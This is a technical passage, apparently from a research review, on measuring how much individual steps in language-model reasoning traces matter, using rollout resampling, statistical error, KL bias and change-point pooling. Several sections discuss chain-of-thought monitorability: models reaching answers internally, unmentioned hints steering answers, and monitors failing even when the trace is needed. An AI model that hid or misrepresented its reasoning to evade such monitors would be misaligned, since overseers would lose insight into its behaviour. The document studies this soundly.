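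The necessity score counts the original trace as a certain success because its later steps stay fixed, but it resamples the later steps in the traces used for comparison. A lucky later step can therefore make an earlier one look necessary. Suppose a coding agent repairs a difficult bug in 20% of rollouts, with or without a particular remark in its plan, and the original trace is one of the successes. The remark has an advantage of zero, but its necessity score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

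The results on problems of different difficulty fit this pattern. The next table gives the average number of steps before and after pruning.

| Model that wrote the traces | GSM8K steps | AIME steps | AIME accuracy before pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 8.1 → 2.0 | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 → 1.3 | 120.3 → 96.9 | 25.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 23.9 → 3.0 | 108.7 → 76.7 | 43.3% |
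| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7 → 3.2 | 157.8 → 68.3 | 79.2% |

On the easy problems, the method removed more than half of the steps in every case. On AIME, it removed 2%, 19%, 29% and 57% of the steps, with more removed from the more accurate models. The 2% for Qwen-2.5-72B may understate how many of its steps are unnecessary, because a model that usually fails will also usually fail after a step is replaced, which makes every step look necessary. The figure may also be low for a simpler reason. The method prunes only traces that reach the right answer, so if the averages include the other traces at full length, a model with few correct traces can't show much shortening.

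The last two rows also don't show how well the original model would have recovered, because a different model wrote the continuations. Qwen-2.5-72B continued QwQ-32B's traces, and DeepSeek-V3 continued DeepSeek-R1's.

Accuracy rose after pruning in most settings, for example from 90% to 97% for Qwen-2.5-72B on GSM8K. But the method uses the correct answer to decide what to prune, so a model can't get this gain on a new problem. Yu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,229 pruned traces. Its average reasoning length on MATH-500 fell from 77 steps to 33, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. Training on the unpruned versions of the same traces shortened its reasoning less, to 55 steps, but raised its accuracy more, to 81.6%. Pruning therefore accounts for only part of the shortening, and it may have reduced the accuracy gain for this model.

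*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* used the same kind of score to prune traces on ten questions. Even before pruning, no score was close to zero. After pruning, the highest score rose from 0.60 to 1.00. Dropping the weakest steps can't by itself raise the maximum, so some of the remaining steps must have become more necessary, unless the figures are averages for whole questions. The result is weak evidence of how much of a typical trace is redundant, because it covers only ten questions and the replacement steps were corrupted or incompatible.

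### Checks that come after the answer

The same paper has better evidence about one common kind of step, in which a reasoning model rechecks an answer it has already reached. Rechecking corrected five of DeepSeek-R1's initially wrong answers, and all five corrections concerned the answer's format. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong.

The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct itself. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to find the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model corrected its answer in 43 cases. However, the researchers knew these answers were wrong, and the same prompt might also make a model change right answers.

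A check that finds nothing wrong will have little influence on its own trace, even if checking is worthwhile. If a model makes an error in 5% of its solutions and its checks catch every one, the checks in the other 95% will score near zero, but a model that stopped checking would lose five percentage points of accuracy. Justifying the removal of a kind of check therefore requires knowing how often it catches errors across many traces. For the two models above, late checks on mathematics problems hardly ever caught one.

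Doubts that arise before the model has settled on an answer are probably less decorative than later ones, because expressions of uncertainty ranked highly for importance in the resampling studies.

### About two steps in a hundred

Du and colleagues give the clearest count based on resampling. They count a step as load-bearing if it moves the answer's probability by more than ten percentage points. With thinking mode off, these steps made up 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps on held-out problems from five benchmarks, and 2.3% on AMC 23. The share was even lower with thinking mode on.

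The other 98% are not all decorative, because small effects can add up. The two methods also divide the text differently, since Zhao and colleagues score sentences and Du and colleagues score paragraphs.

On easy problems, fewer traces contain a step that affects the answer, because the model would have reached the same answer anyway. Thinking mode has a similar effect. Du and colleagues measured the share of responses in which most rollouts from every step ended correctly. Switching on thinking mode in Qwen3-1.7B raised this share from 24% to 61%. With thinking mode off, moving from the smallest model to the largest raised it from 25% to 39%. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking and scale help by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

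That description goes too far for thinking mode. Rollouts from the first step include all the thinking that follows, so a high success rate there means that the model will reliably find the answer if it is allowed to think, but it may not have the answer yet. The rise from 24% to 61% suggests that the thinking is useful, although hardly any single step is indispensable.

Leaving out the longest fifth of the thinking traces probably raised the 61% somewhat, because long traces tend to come from hard problems. But even if none of the omitted traces qualified, the share would still be about 49%, twice the figure without thinking.

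### When a hint does the work

Du and colleagues also show how a cue in the prompt can make a whole trace look decorative. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, 100 personal stories in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. The model said the story's author was not in the wrong 37% of the time without a cue and 95% of the time when the prompt suggested that answer.

At least one step was load-bearing in 58% of responses without the cue and 15% of responses with it. In the example that Du and colleagues show, nearly every rollout from every point in the trace ends in the suggested answer, so no step can raise that answer's probability much further. Even a sentence that openly mentions the cue would score close to zero. The cue had a large effect on the answer, but comparing these rollouts misses it because both sets have the cue in their prompt. Measuring that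 effect requires resampling with and without the cue.

Macar and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that a hint's influence was spread thinly over the trace. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

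They then added these traces, one sentence at a time, to a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and drew 100 rollouts after each sentence. As more of the trace was added, the model gave the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, with the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often in its traces.

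The rise itself is expected, since each of these traces ends in the hinted answer, but it matters that the rise is gradual. If 100 sentences each raise the probability of the hinted answer by half a percentage point, together they raise it by 50 points, yet a search for steps above ten points finds nothing. Summing the advantages would reveal the shift, so the total is worth checking when no single step in a trace has a large effect.

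The two experiments suggest that the same sentences can look decorative or influential depending on the prompt. When the prompt contains a strong cue, the answer is nearly certain from the beginning and the text seems to add nothing, but the same text may be enough to lead the model to that answer when the cue is removed. The experiments used different models and questions, so it would be worth measuring one set of traces with and without the cue.

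### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

A step may have no influence because the model has already reached its answer internally. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to predict the final answer at points throughout each trace in three ways: training a probe (a small classifier) on the model's activations, forcing the model to answer immediately, and having another model read the text so far and report whether the reasoning model had committed to an answer.

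On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the reader could tell. In 215 of 522 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. One question asked what the term "New World Order" means. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed above 90%.

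Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the trace went on, and found that the two rates were closer on harder questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the rates was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the harder set, the evidence inside the model and in the written trace therefore grew at nearly the same rate. The difference between datasets was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, with a gap of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

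Signs of reconsideration were also less than half as common, per step, in the traces where confidence stayed high throughout. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that these signs reflect real uncertainty. They found no consistent link in timing between a particular change of mind in the text and a change in the probe's confidence, so the finding applies more to whole traces than to single steps.

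Models will probably do a growing share of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a written trace when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces. On a fixed set of problems, steps should then matter less as models improve. Boppana and colleagues saw signs of this within the DeepSeek-R1 family, where probes could read the answer earlier in the largest model.

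Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend, with fewer decorative steps in larger models. Both results can hold because the decorative share depends on how much a model writes. A model that does more reasoning internally but repeats itself less could have a smaller decorative share than a weaker, wordier one. The models in that comparison also came from different families with different training.

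### What a low score permits

For someone who pays by the token, a low score is a reason to try a shorter trace and check whether accuracy holds. Deleting every low-scoring step at once could hurt accuracy, because some of those steps may be substitutes for one another.

Nor does it show that the model is pretending, since a step can lack influence simply because the problem was easy.

A step with no influence can still inform a reader. Suppose the coding agent writes "the existing tests will not catch this case" and then produces the same patch it would have produced without that sentence. A reviewer would still want to see the sentence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, which is a reason to be cautious about cutting text only because the answer stays the same without it.

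Shortening traces doesn't always harm oversight, however. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that when models were trained to reason more briefly, their traces mostly became worse guides to how they would answer related questions, but mostly remained as useful for detecting when something inserted into the prompt had influenced the answer. Where traces did become less useful for detecting this, the decline was larger the more training had shortened them relative to the original model's.

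An influential step can also be uninformative to a reader. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates monitoring failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, including cases where the model needed the trace to reach its answer. A reviewer who keeps only the high-scoring steps therefore can't assume that they contain everything worth knowing.

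Training can also change how much of a trace is decorative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a trace to retain as much information as possible about the model's output. The method helped monitors predict behaviour on three safety benchmarks and made reasoning that affects the outcome more common. A decorative share measured on one model may therefore no longer hold after its next round of training.

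## How many samples does a reliable importance map need?

An importance map lists the importance scores of all the steps in one trace. Reliably detecting a ten-point change in the success rate at a single step takes about 400 rollouts from each prefix. The main resampling studies used 50 or 100, which is enough to find large effects but not small ones. A map also involves hundreds of comparisons, so some steps will look important by chance.

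### The error of one comparison

Suppose a researcher draws n rollouts from just before a step and m from just after it, and the true success rates are p₁ and p₂. The share of successes in the first batch varies by chance with a variance of p₁(1 − p₁)/n, and the same goes for the second batch. The batches are independent, so their variances add up, and the standard error of the difference is

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/m]

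The standard error of the difference between two success rates is largest when both rates are 50%. With 50 rollouts for each rate, it is then √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. A step with no effect would then appear to change the success rate by more than ten points about one time in three.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance only 5% of the time. Here that means 19.6 points. But a step with a true effect of 19.6 points would pass the test only half the time, because the measured effect is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of passing, the usual target, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

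smallest detectable change ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

Du and colleagues use this calculation to show that, in the worst case, detecting a change of about 28 percentage points takes 50 rollouts per prefix, and detecting a change of ten points takes about 392. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many.

Their more favourable figure of 17 points for a success rate of 10%, where the variance is smaller, is too optimistic. A rate of 10% can't fall by 17 points, so it would have to rise to 27%, where the variance is larger. With that larger variance, 50 rollouts on each side would detect the rise only about 60% of the time, and an 80% chance of detection requires a rise of about 23 points.

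Small samples are also weak evidence that a step is decorative. If 25 of 50 rollouts succeed with a step and 25 of 50 succeed without it, its measured advantage is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −20 to +20 percentage points. With 100 rollouts on each side, the interval still runs from about −14 to +14.

### What the meaning filter costs

Counterfactual importance leaves fewer rollouts to compare, because it drops those in which the model wrote much the same step again. If 20 of 100 rollouts remain, the standard error of the difference between them and 100 rollouts with the original step is √(0.25/20 + 0.25/100) = 0.12. The smallest detectable difference is then about 0.34, compared with 0.20 if all 100 were kept.

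Adding rollouts on the "with" side hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would only lower the detectable difference to 0.31. Returning it to 0.20 would take 500 rollouts on the "without" side. For counterfactual++ importance, Macar and colleagues use a stricter filter that keeps only rollouts in which the removed content never reappears. If half of the 20 surviving rollouts mention that content later, ten remain, and the detectable difference rises to 0.46.

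However, the filter also makes the effect larger. In the earlier example, where 80% of regenerated steps repeated "reproduce the bug", the advantage was 0.1 and the filtered difference was 0.5. With 100 rollouts on each side, a researcher would detect the advantage about half the time. Filtering leaves only about 20 rollouts on one side, but the researcher would almost certainly detect the larger difference.

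This holds in general if repeats work exactly as well as the original step. Repeats shrink the advantage by more than the filter increases the error, so the filtered comparison is more likely to detect a real effect even though it uses fewer rollouts.

### Why KL scores start above zero

Errors in an advantage score can go in either direction, so they average out to zero. A KL divergence can't be negative, so any chance difference between the two batches raises it. When two distributions are close, the divergence is approximately

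KL ≈ ½ Σ (difference in the share of outcome i)² / pᵢ

where pᵢ is the true probability of outcome i. If the step has no effect, the squared difference averages pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by pᵢ leaves 1 − pᵢ, and adding this up over k possible outcomes gives k − 1. So for a step with no effect,

average KL ≈ (k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

With two outcomes and 100 rollouts on each side, that is 0.01 nats.

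The statistical literature supports this formula. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) shows that 2n times the divergence between a sample of size n and the true distribution approaches a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has a mean of k − 1, so one sample contributes about (k − 1)/(2n). *A Kullback–Leibler divergence test for multivariate extremes* (Engelke, Naveau and Zhou, 2026) derives a test for two samples of equal size. The test statistic adds the divergences in both directions, so half its average is the value for one direction, (k − 1)/n, which matches the formula.

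The chi-square distribution also describes how much a single score can vary by chance. With two outcomes and 100 rollouts on each side, a step with no effect will score above 0.038 nats about one time in 20.

The bias grows with the number of outcome categories. With the six categories of the blackmail study and 100 rollouts on each side, a step with no effect would score 0.05 nats on average, more than the resampling importance of 0.044 nats for "reproduce the bug" in the example above. If only 20 rollouts passed the filter, the average would be 0.15 nats. Engelke and colleagues note that in their own test, too few categories can hide a real difference, while too many leave too few observations in each category to estimate the divergence well.

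Averaging over many sentences doesn't remove this bias, because it always pushes the score upwards. The bias can also distort comparisons between kinds of sentence. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) describes a similar problem with word statistics. The KL divergence between the words that appear near a given word and the words in the whole text tends to be larger for rare words, and much of that tendency comes from sampling error.

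In reasoning traces, the equivalent of a rare word is a step with few surviving rollouts. In the *Thought Anchors* experiments, calculations had fewer surviving rollouts than plans, so their scores were biased upward more. They still scored lower, so this bias can't explain why plans ranked higher. But it may have inflated the score of problem setup, which also had few surviving rollouts.

The simplest correction is to subtract the expected bias. For entropy, the long-established Miller–Madow correction uses (k − 1)/2n, where k is the number of outcomes that occurred. *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) finds it too crude for measuring divergence, because it gives the same correction to any two distributions with the same number of occupied categories, however uneven they are.

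It is better to estimate the bias from the data. Engelke and colleagues randomly split one sample in half, compute the divergence between the halves and repeat this many times. They then divide the results by two, because each half contains only half as many observations. For 20 filtered rollouts and 100 unfiltered ones, a researcher could pool all 120 and repeatedly split them at random into groups of 20 and 100. If the effect is real, the divergence between the original groups should be higher than nearly all of the divergences between the random groups.

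### Rare outcomes and smoothing

The formula for the bias works when every outcome appears at least several times in each batch. It fails when one outcome is almost certain. Suppose 98% of rollouts succeed, with or without the step. A batch of 100 then has a 13% chance of containing no failures. If the batch with the step has no failures and the batch without it has at least one, the KL divergence is infinite. This would happen in more than a tenth of comparisons, even though the step does nothing.

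Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, point out that the raw estimate has infinite bias because there is always some chance that an outcome is missing from one sample. The formula above describes typical scores when this is too unlikely to matter in practice.

Smoothing, which adds a small number to the counts, keeps the score finite but doesn't remove its bias. Bu and colleagues add a constant to the counts of the second distribution only. One part of the resulting bias is always upward and the other can be downward, so they may partly cancel. In *Bayesian estimation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence for categorical systems* (2023), Camaglia, Nemenman and colleagues report a consensus that estimates based on observed frequencies are typically strongly biased, with or without added counts. Their own estimator is most useful when there are many categories, and they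 tested it with at least 400.

For the step that has no effect, at a success rate of 98%, adding 1 to every count on both sides gives an average score of about 0.007 nats, while adding 0.1 gives about 0.014. The constant matters far more for decisive steps. In the earlier example, it changed the score from 1.6 to 2.8 nats. Published scores should therefore be reported with the constant used.

Another option is to replace KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds one bit. DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013) recommend it in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*. The bootstrap estimates error by repeatedly redrawing samples from the observed data, and it doesn't work for KL divergence because some redrawn samples will lack an outcome and give an infinite value.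 If 50 of 100 rollouts succeed without a step and all 100 succeed with it, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.31 bits, with no smoothing. It is still biased upwards in small samples, but the bootstrap can estimate and reduce that bias.

### The price of one map

The traces in the *Thought Anchors* experiments averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. If rollouts are about as long as the text they replace, a rollout from an average point in the trace has about 2,100 tokens left to write. With 100 rollouts per sentence, one map takes

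144 × 100 × 2,100 ≈ 30 million tokens

This is about 7,200 times the length of the trace. Maps for all 20 traces would take about 600 million tokens. The next table shows what greater precision requires for a trace of this length.

| Rollouts per prefix | Smallest detectable change, worst case | Average KL with no effect, two outcomes | Tokens for one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points | 0.020 nats | 15 million |
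| 100 | 20 points | 0.010 nats | 30 million |
| 200 | 14 points | 0.005 nats | 61 million |
| 392 | 10 points | 0.003 nats | 119 million |

The number of tokens generated grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more steps to measure and each rollout is longer. With the same sentence length and number of rollouts per sentence, a trace of 600 sentences would require about 17 times as many tokens as one of 144.

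### Hundreds of comparisons at once

The detectable changes in the table apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. A map of 144 sentences requires 144 comparisons. If none of the sentences has an effect and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, about seven will look significant.

Du and colleagues measured the problem with simulated traces that matched their real ones in length and success rate. They used a stricter test than usual, which flagged a step only if there was significant evidence that the step changed the success rate by more than ten points. It still flagged at least one step in 14% to 25% of flat traces, in which no step had any effect. The rate was highest for simulations based on thinking traces, which have the most steps.

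The standard remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of flagged steps that are false alarms. It ranks the steps by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The more steps are tested, the smaller a p-value has to be for its step to be flagged. If only one step in a trace of 300 matters, its p-value generally has to be below 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. With 50 rollouts on each side and a success rate near 50%, this requires an observed change of about 38 points, compared with 20 for a single test, even without the requirement that the change exceed ten points.

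In the simulations, the correction reduced false alarms to at most 0.2% of flat traces, but it also missed most of the real effects:

| True change at one step | Detected without correction | Detected with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 18–19% | At most 1.3% |
| 20 points | 38–42% | At most 4.8% |
| 30 points | 81–82% | At most 33% |

More rollouts would solve this but would use many more tokens. Suppose one sentence out of 144 changes the success rate by ten points. A researcher using the ordinary test would need about 980 rollouts per prefix, in the worst case, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change after the correction. One map would then take nearly 300 million tokens.

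Real traces have no known answer to check against, so Du and colleagues tested whether flagged steps replicated. They randomly split the 50 rollouts from each prefix into halves of 25, flagged steps using one half without applying the correction, and ran the same test on those steps using the other half. Only 10% to 36% of the flagged steps passed again, depending on the model and the reward.

Some of the remaining 64% to 90% could still be real, because a test with only 25 rollouts on each side would often miss a real effect the second time. The direction of the effect is more informative. It matched between the two halves for only 51% to 69% of flagged steps, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If real effects always kept their direction and false ones did so half the time, between 2% and 38% of the flagged steps would have been real.

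The measured effects also shrank to between 15% and 59% of their original size. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because selecting the largest measured effects favours steps whose rollouts happened to exaggerate them. On these figures, a step that seems to raise the success rate by 40 points in the first half would raise it by an average of 6 to 24 points in the second. Anyone who picks out a map's top steps should therefore re-estimate their effects from fresh rollouts.

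Du and colleagues avoided these problems by pooling rollouts from neighbouring steps. On the real traces, the uncorrected step-by-step test flagged three to ten times as many steps as their method did. To see whether the extra flags were real effects that pooling had missed, they counted flags in stretches of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's traces where pooling had found no change. They found only 1.17 times as many as in a matching simulation of pure noise, so most of the extra flags were probably noise.

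### Many rollouts, few problems

More rollouts make the map of a particular trace more precise, but they don't show whether other traces would look the same. For a claim about reasoning in general, such as that plans matter more than calculations, the number of problems matters too. If a researcher measures the average difference between plans and calculations in J problems, with R rollouts per prefix, the error of the overall average is roughly

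variance of the average = B/J + W/(J × R)

B is the variance of the true difference from problem to problem, and W/R is the sampling variance of the estimate for one problem. More rollouts shrink only W/R. If the true difference has a standard deviation of ten points between problems, testing ten problems leaves a standard error of about three points, even with unlimited rollouts. Halving that error would take 40 problems.

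*Thought Anchors* estimates the average trace length from 20 traces, with a 95% confidence interval of 117 to 172 sentences. The sentences in each trace can be counted exactly, so this uncertainty comes from having only 20 traces, which vary in length. An average importance score from the same traces has this kind of uncertainty as well as the error from sampling rollouts.

The large number of sentences doesn't make up for the small number of problems either. The 20 traces contain nearly 2,900 sentences, but sentences from the same problem share its difficulty, possible methods and typical mistakes. If the scores within each problem had a correlation of just 0.05, the 2,900 sentences would provide about as much information as 190 independent ones.

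The 180 problems that Du and colleagues used support general claims better, although the ten responses to each problem are not independent either.

The best way to use a fixed number of tokens depends on the question. The 600 million tokens needed for 20 maps with 100 rollouts per prefix could instead produce 200 maps with ten rollouts per prefix. Those maps would be nearly useless for picking out a particular step, but they would give a better estimate of the average advantage of plans. KL divergence would be a poor measure to use for them, because with ten rollouts on each side its bias is about 0.1 nats even when there are only two possible outcomes.

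The choice of problems also limits what researchers can conclude. Bogdan and colleagues had good reason to select problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and Du and colleagues agree that advantage is most informative at the edge of a model's abilities. But a high average importance score on such problems doesn't show that steps matter as much in ordinary use, where a model may succeed almost every time.

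The screening was also noisy because it used only ten attempts per problem. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of being solved in seven or fewer of ten attempts. If 200 of the 1,000 candidate problems had been that easy, about 14 of them would have passed the screening as moderately difficult. The 100 rollouts from the start of each selected trace give a much better estimate of difficulty, so researchers can use them to check which problems were in the intended range.

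## How can the cost of sampling be cut?

Researchers can use fewer rollouts by combining those from neighbouring steps or from similar steps in other traces, or by sampling only where the outcome changes. For a single trace, combining neighbouring steps has the best evidence. With 50 rollouts per prefix, it finds about three quarters of the steps that change the success rate by 20 percentage points, and it almost never flags a step in a trace where the success rate doesn't change. All of these methods assume something about the success rate, for example that it stays level between a few sudden changes.

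### Resampling at every token

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues treated the outcomes along a trace as a time series, which they call Forking Paths Analysis. They studied GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks, ranging from coin-flip puzzles to short stories. For each question, the model wrote one answer by always picking the most likely token. At every position in that answer, they took up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the results by each token's probability to get the outcome distribution at that position. Analyzing one answer took about a million tokens and cost about $2.

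They then measured how far each distribution was from the first, which reduces the series to a single line. A Bayesian change-point model divides the line into segments, fits a level and a slope to each, and estimates how likely a sudden change is at each position. They counted an answer as having a change point if the probability of at least one change was more than nine times the probability of none.

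By that standard, 63% of answers had a change point on the task of joining the last letters of four names. The share was 43% on MMLU, about 30% on the mathematics tasks and on HotpotQA (trivia questions that require several facts), and zero on coin flips. Some changes came at unlikely places. In one word problem, the leading final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption", and $504 if it continued with a word.

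Reducing each distribution to its distance from the starting one loses information. If the shares of three answers start at 50%, 25% and 25%, a distribution of 50%, 50% and 0% is exactly as far from the start as one of 50%, 0% and 50%. The line showing that distance would stay flat even if the shares jumped from one to the other.

The change-point model also misses forks that the model didn't take, because a token it never wrote can't affect the later positions. For these, Bigelow and colleagues used survival analysis, which tracks the chance of getting through a series of risks. The hazard h at a token is the total probability of the alternatives that would have led to a very different outcome distribution. With two possible outcomes, their threshold corresponds to a shift of more than 42 percentage points. The chance of reaching token t without such a fork is

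survival = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

The paper prints a different formula, one minus the product of the hazards, but that formula would give values that rise along the answer, while the paper's curves fall. Small hazards compound quickly, so a hazard of 1% at each of 150 tokens leaves a survival of 22%. Average survival at the end of an answer ranged from 13% on MMLU to 33% on AQuA.

It was only 20% on coin flips, where the other analysis found no change points. This could be due to forks that the model didn't take, or to noise. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each continuation by its probability. If they sampled the continuations in the ordinary way, the likely ones already appeared more often, so the weighting counts their probability twice. One or two of the 30 continuations could then dominate an estimate, and chance differences between alternatives would look like forks.

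*Forking Fast* (2026) draws fewer samples at each position and spaces the positions farther apart. To separate real changes from noise in the sparser data, it uses a statistical model in which the outcome distribution stays constant, or drifts slowly, for long stretches.

### Fitting level segments to the success rate

Du and colleagues make a similar assumption about steps, that the success rate stays constant over a run of prefixes and then jumps. For example, a coding agent might have a success rate of 50% at ten successive prefixes and 60% at the next ten. With 50 rollouts per prefix, comparing only the two prefixes on either side of the jump will usually miss it. But if the rate is constant within each group of ten, the rollouts can be pooled to compare 500 against 500. Every step within a group then has an advantage of zero, and the step between the groups has an advantage equal to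 the jump.

The first task is to choose the segments. For a segment with K successes in N rollouts, and so a success rate of p = K/N, the misfit is

cost = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

The PELT algorithm finds the boundaries that minimise the total cost plus a fixed penalty for each boundary. Without the penalty, it would add boundaries wherever the rate varied by chance. In the example, treating all 20 prefixes as one segment gives a cost of 688.1, and splitting them in the middle gives 683.1. The reduction of 5.1 is less than the penalty of 6 that Du and colleagues used for most of their data, so the algorithm wouldn't split them. With 25 prefixes on each side, the reduction is 12.6, so it would keep the boundary. Real counts vary around these figures, and in simulations the algorithm detected a ten-point change 54% of the time with ten prefixes on each side and 96% of the time with 25.

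Du and colleagues set the penalty by simulating flat traces, in which no step has any effect. They chose the smallest penalty at which at most 2% of those traces received a boundary. False boundaries are more likely in longer traces, so the penalty was 5 for short GSM8K traces and 8 for the longer AIME traces with thinking mode on.

A boundary shows only that the success rate changed, so the next test measures the size of the change. Du and colleagues use a Beta distribution to calculate how probable each possible success rate is, given the counts in each segment. They keep the boundary if the change is at least 95% likely to exceed ten percentage points. Changes only slightly larger than ten points need many more prefixes to pass. If the rates are near 50%, a measured change of 12 points needs about 68 prefixes on each side of the boundary, while a change of 20 points needs about three.

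In the last test, which checks location, Du and colleagues slide the boundary back and forth and keep it only if no other position fits the data almost as well. In simulations of 20-point changes, boundaries that passed this test were at the right step 97% of the time. For the self-advantage measure, the algorithm proposed 17,310 boundaries in the real traces. Of these, 10,061 passed the size test, and 7,563 also passed the location test. Those 7,563 are the load-bearing steps in their results, and the median change at them was about 31 points.

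On simulated traces with one change, the whole procedure found the exact step in 46% to 54% of cases for a 15-point change, 73% to 77% for 20 points, and 96% for 30 points. It wrongly flagged a step in one to four of every 10,000 traces with no change. Separate tests without a correction found only about 40% of the 20-point changes and produced far more false alarms.

By the earlier calculation for a trace of 144 sentences, separate tests with a correction would need about 245 rollouts per prefix to find 80% of 20-point changes. Pooling finds nearly as many with 50 rollouts per prefix.

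Du and colleagues also tested real traces, flagging steps with half of the rollouts and checking them with the other half. Of the flagged steps, 97% to 99% passed again, compared with 10% to 36% for separate tests. The effects had the same direction in more than 98% of cases and kept 93% to 98% of their original size.

### Gradual and brief changes

The method's main weakness is that it can attribute a gradual change to a single step. If an agent's chance of success rises from 40% to 80% by four points at each of ten steps, none of those steps is load-bearing by the ten-point standard. But the method can only represent the climb as one or more jumps. In simulations, it flagged a step in 81% of traces where the climb was spread across five steps and in 67% of those where it was spread across ten.

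The replication test doesn't catch this error, because both halves of the rollouts contain the same climb. The 97% to 99% figures show that the success rate really changed around the flagged steps, but not that each step caused the change by itself.

Du and colleagues estimated how common gradual climbs are by refitting their traces with half the penalty and looking for staircases, meaning runs of small jumps in the same direction. They found them in 2% to 6% of traces when measuring correctness and in 4% to 13% when measuring self-advantage, with the highest figure for thinking traces. They treat these figures as upper limits. But the real share could be higher, because the check counts only staircases whose jumps are each smaller than ten points, and the algorithm may fit a steep climb with one or two larger jumps. In thinking mode, 59% of the wrong answers built up without any one step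 accounting for half of the rise, which also suggests a higher share, though some of those traces may contain several separate jumps instead of a smooth climb.

To check any flagged step, one can draw 400 fresh rollouts from just before it and 400 from just after it, which is enough to detect a ten-point change. This adds 800 rollouts to the roughly 7,200 needed to map a 144-step trace.

The method also can't detect a change that lasts for only one prefix, because each segment must contain at least two prefixes. If one step raises the success rate from 50% to 90% and the next step undoes it, the method flags neither. Du and colleagues report that such spikes were very rare in their data. In simulations where the success rate shifted for three to five steps and then returned, the method flagged both ends of the shift about 99% of the time.

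### Pooling similar sentences from many traces

In their résumé experiment, Macar and colleagues drew one rollout per sentence and averaged over clusters of similar sentences. They gave each résumé four names, typical of Black or White and male or female candidates. With 500 traces per name, each résumé's 32 clusters drew on 2,000 traces.

The averages are precise because the clusters are large. The difference between two single rollouts has a standard deviation of at most 0.71, so the average over m sentences has a standard error of at most 0.71/√m. If each trace had 40 sentences (an invented figure), each résumé would have 80,000 sentences, and an average cluster would have 2,500. The standard error would then be at most 1.4 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect of about four points. Comparing two prefixes of one trace, with 50 rollouts each, can detect only effects of about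 28 points or more.

Even so, Macar and colleagues list the most extreme clusters for each résumé, and most of those effects are below four points. If 32 clusters had no effect on the decision, the largest measured effect among them would still be about three points, given a standard error of 1.4 points. Some of the smaller effects on the list could therefore be noise.

Pooling across traces still takes many rollouts. Those 80,000 would be enough for 20 complete maps of 40-sentence traces, with 100 rollouts per sentence. Pooling instead measures how a kind of remark affects the decision in general, which let Macar and colleagues test whether that effect helps explain the model's bias. Remarks that pushed the decision towards "yes" tended to appear somewhat more often for Black women than for White men, with a correlation of 0.25 between a cluster's effect and the difference in how often it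 appeared.

The method can't support claims about a single trace. An average effect of zero may mean that a remark never matters, or that it helps in half of the traces and hurts in the other half. The cluster averages can't show which sentence led to a particular candidate's rejection. Finding that sentence requires many rollouts from the trace in which the model rejected the candidate.

### Sampling coarsely first

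Macar and colleagues expect that choosing resampling positions carefully could greatly reduce the computation the approach needs. The simplest way is to start with widely spaced prefixes. The advantages of neighbouring steps add up, so the difference in value between two distant prefixes is the total advantage of the steps between them.

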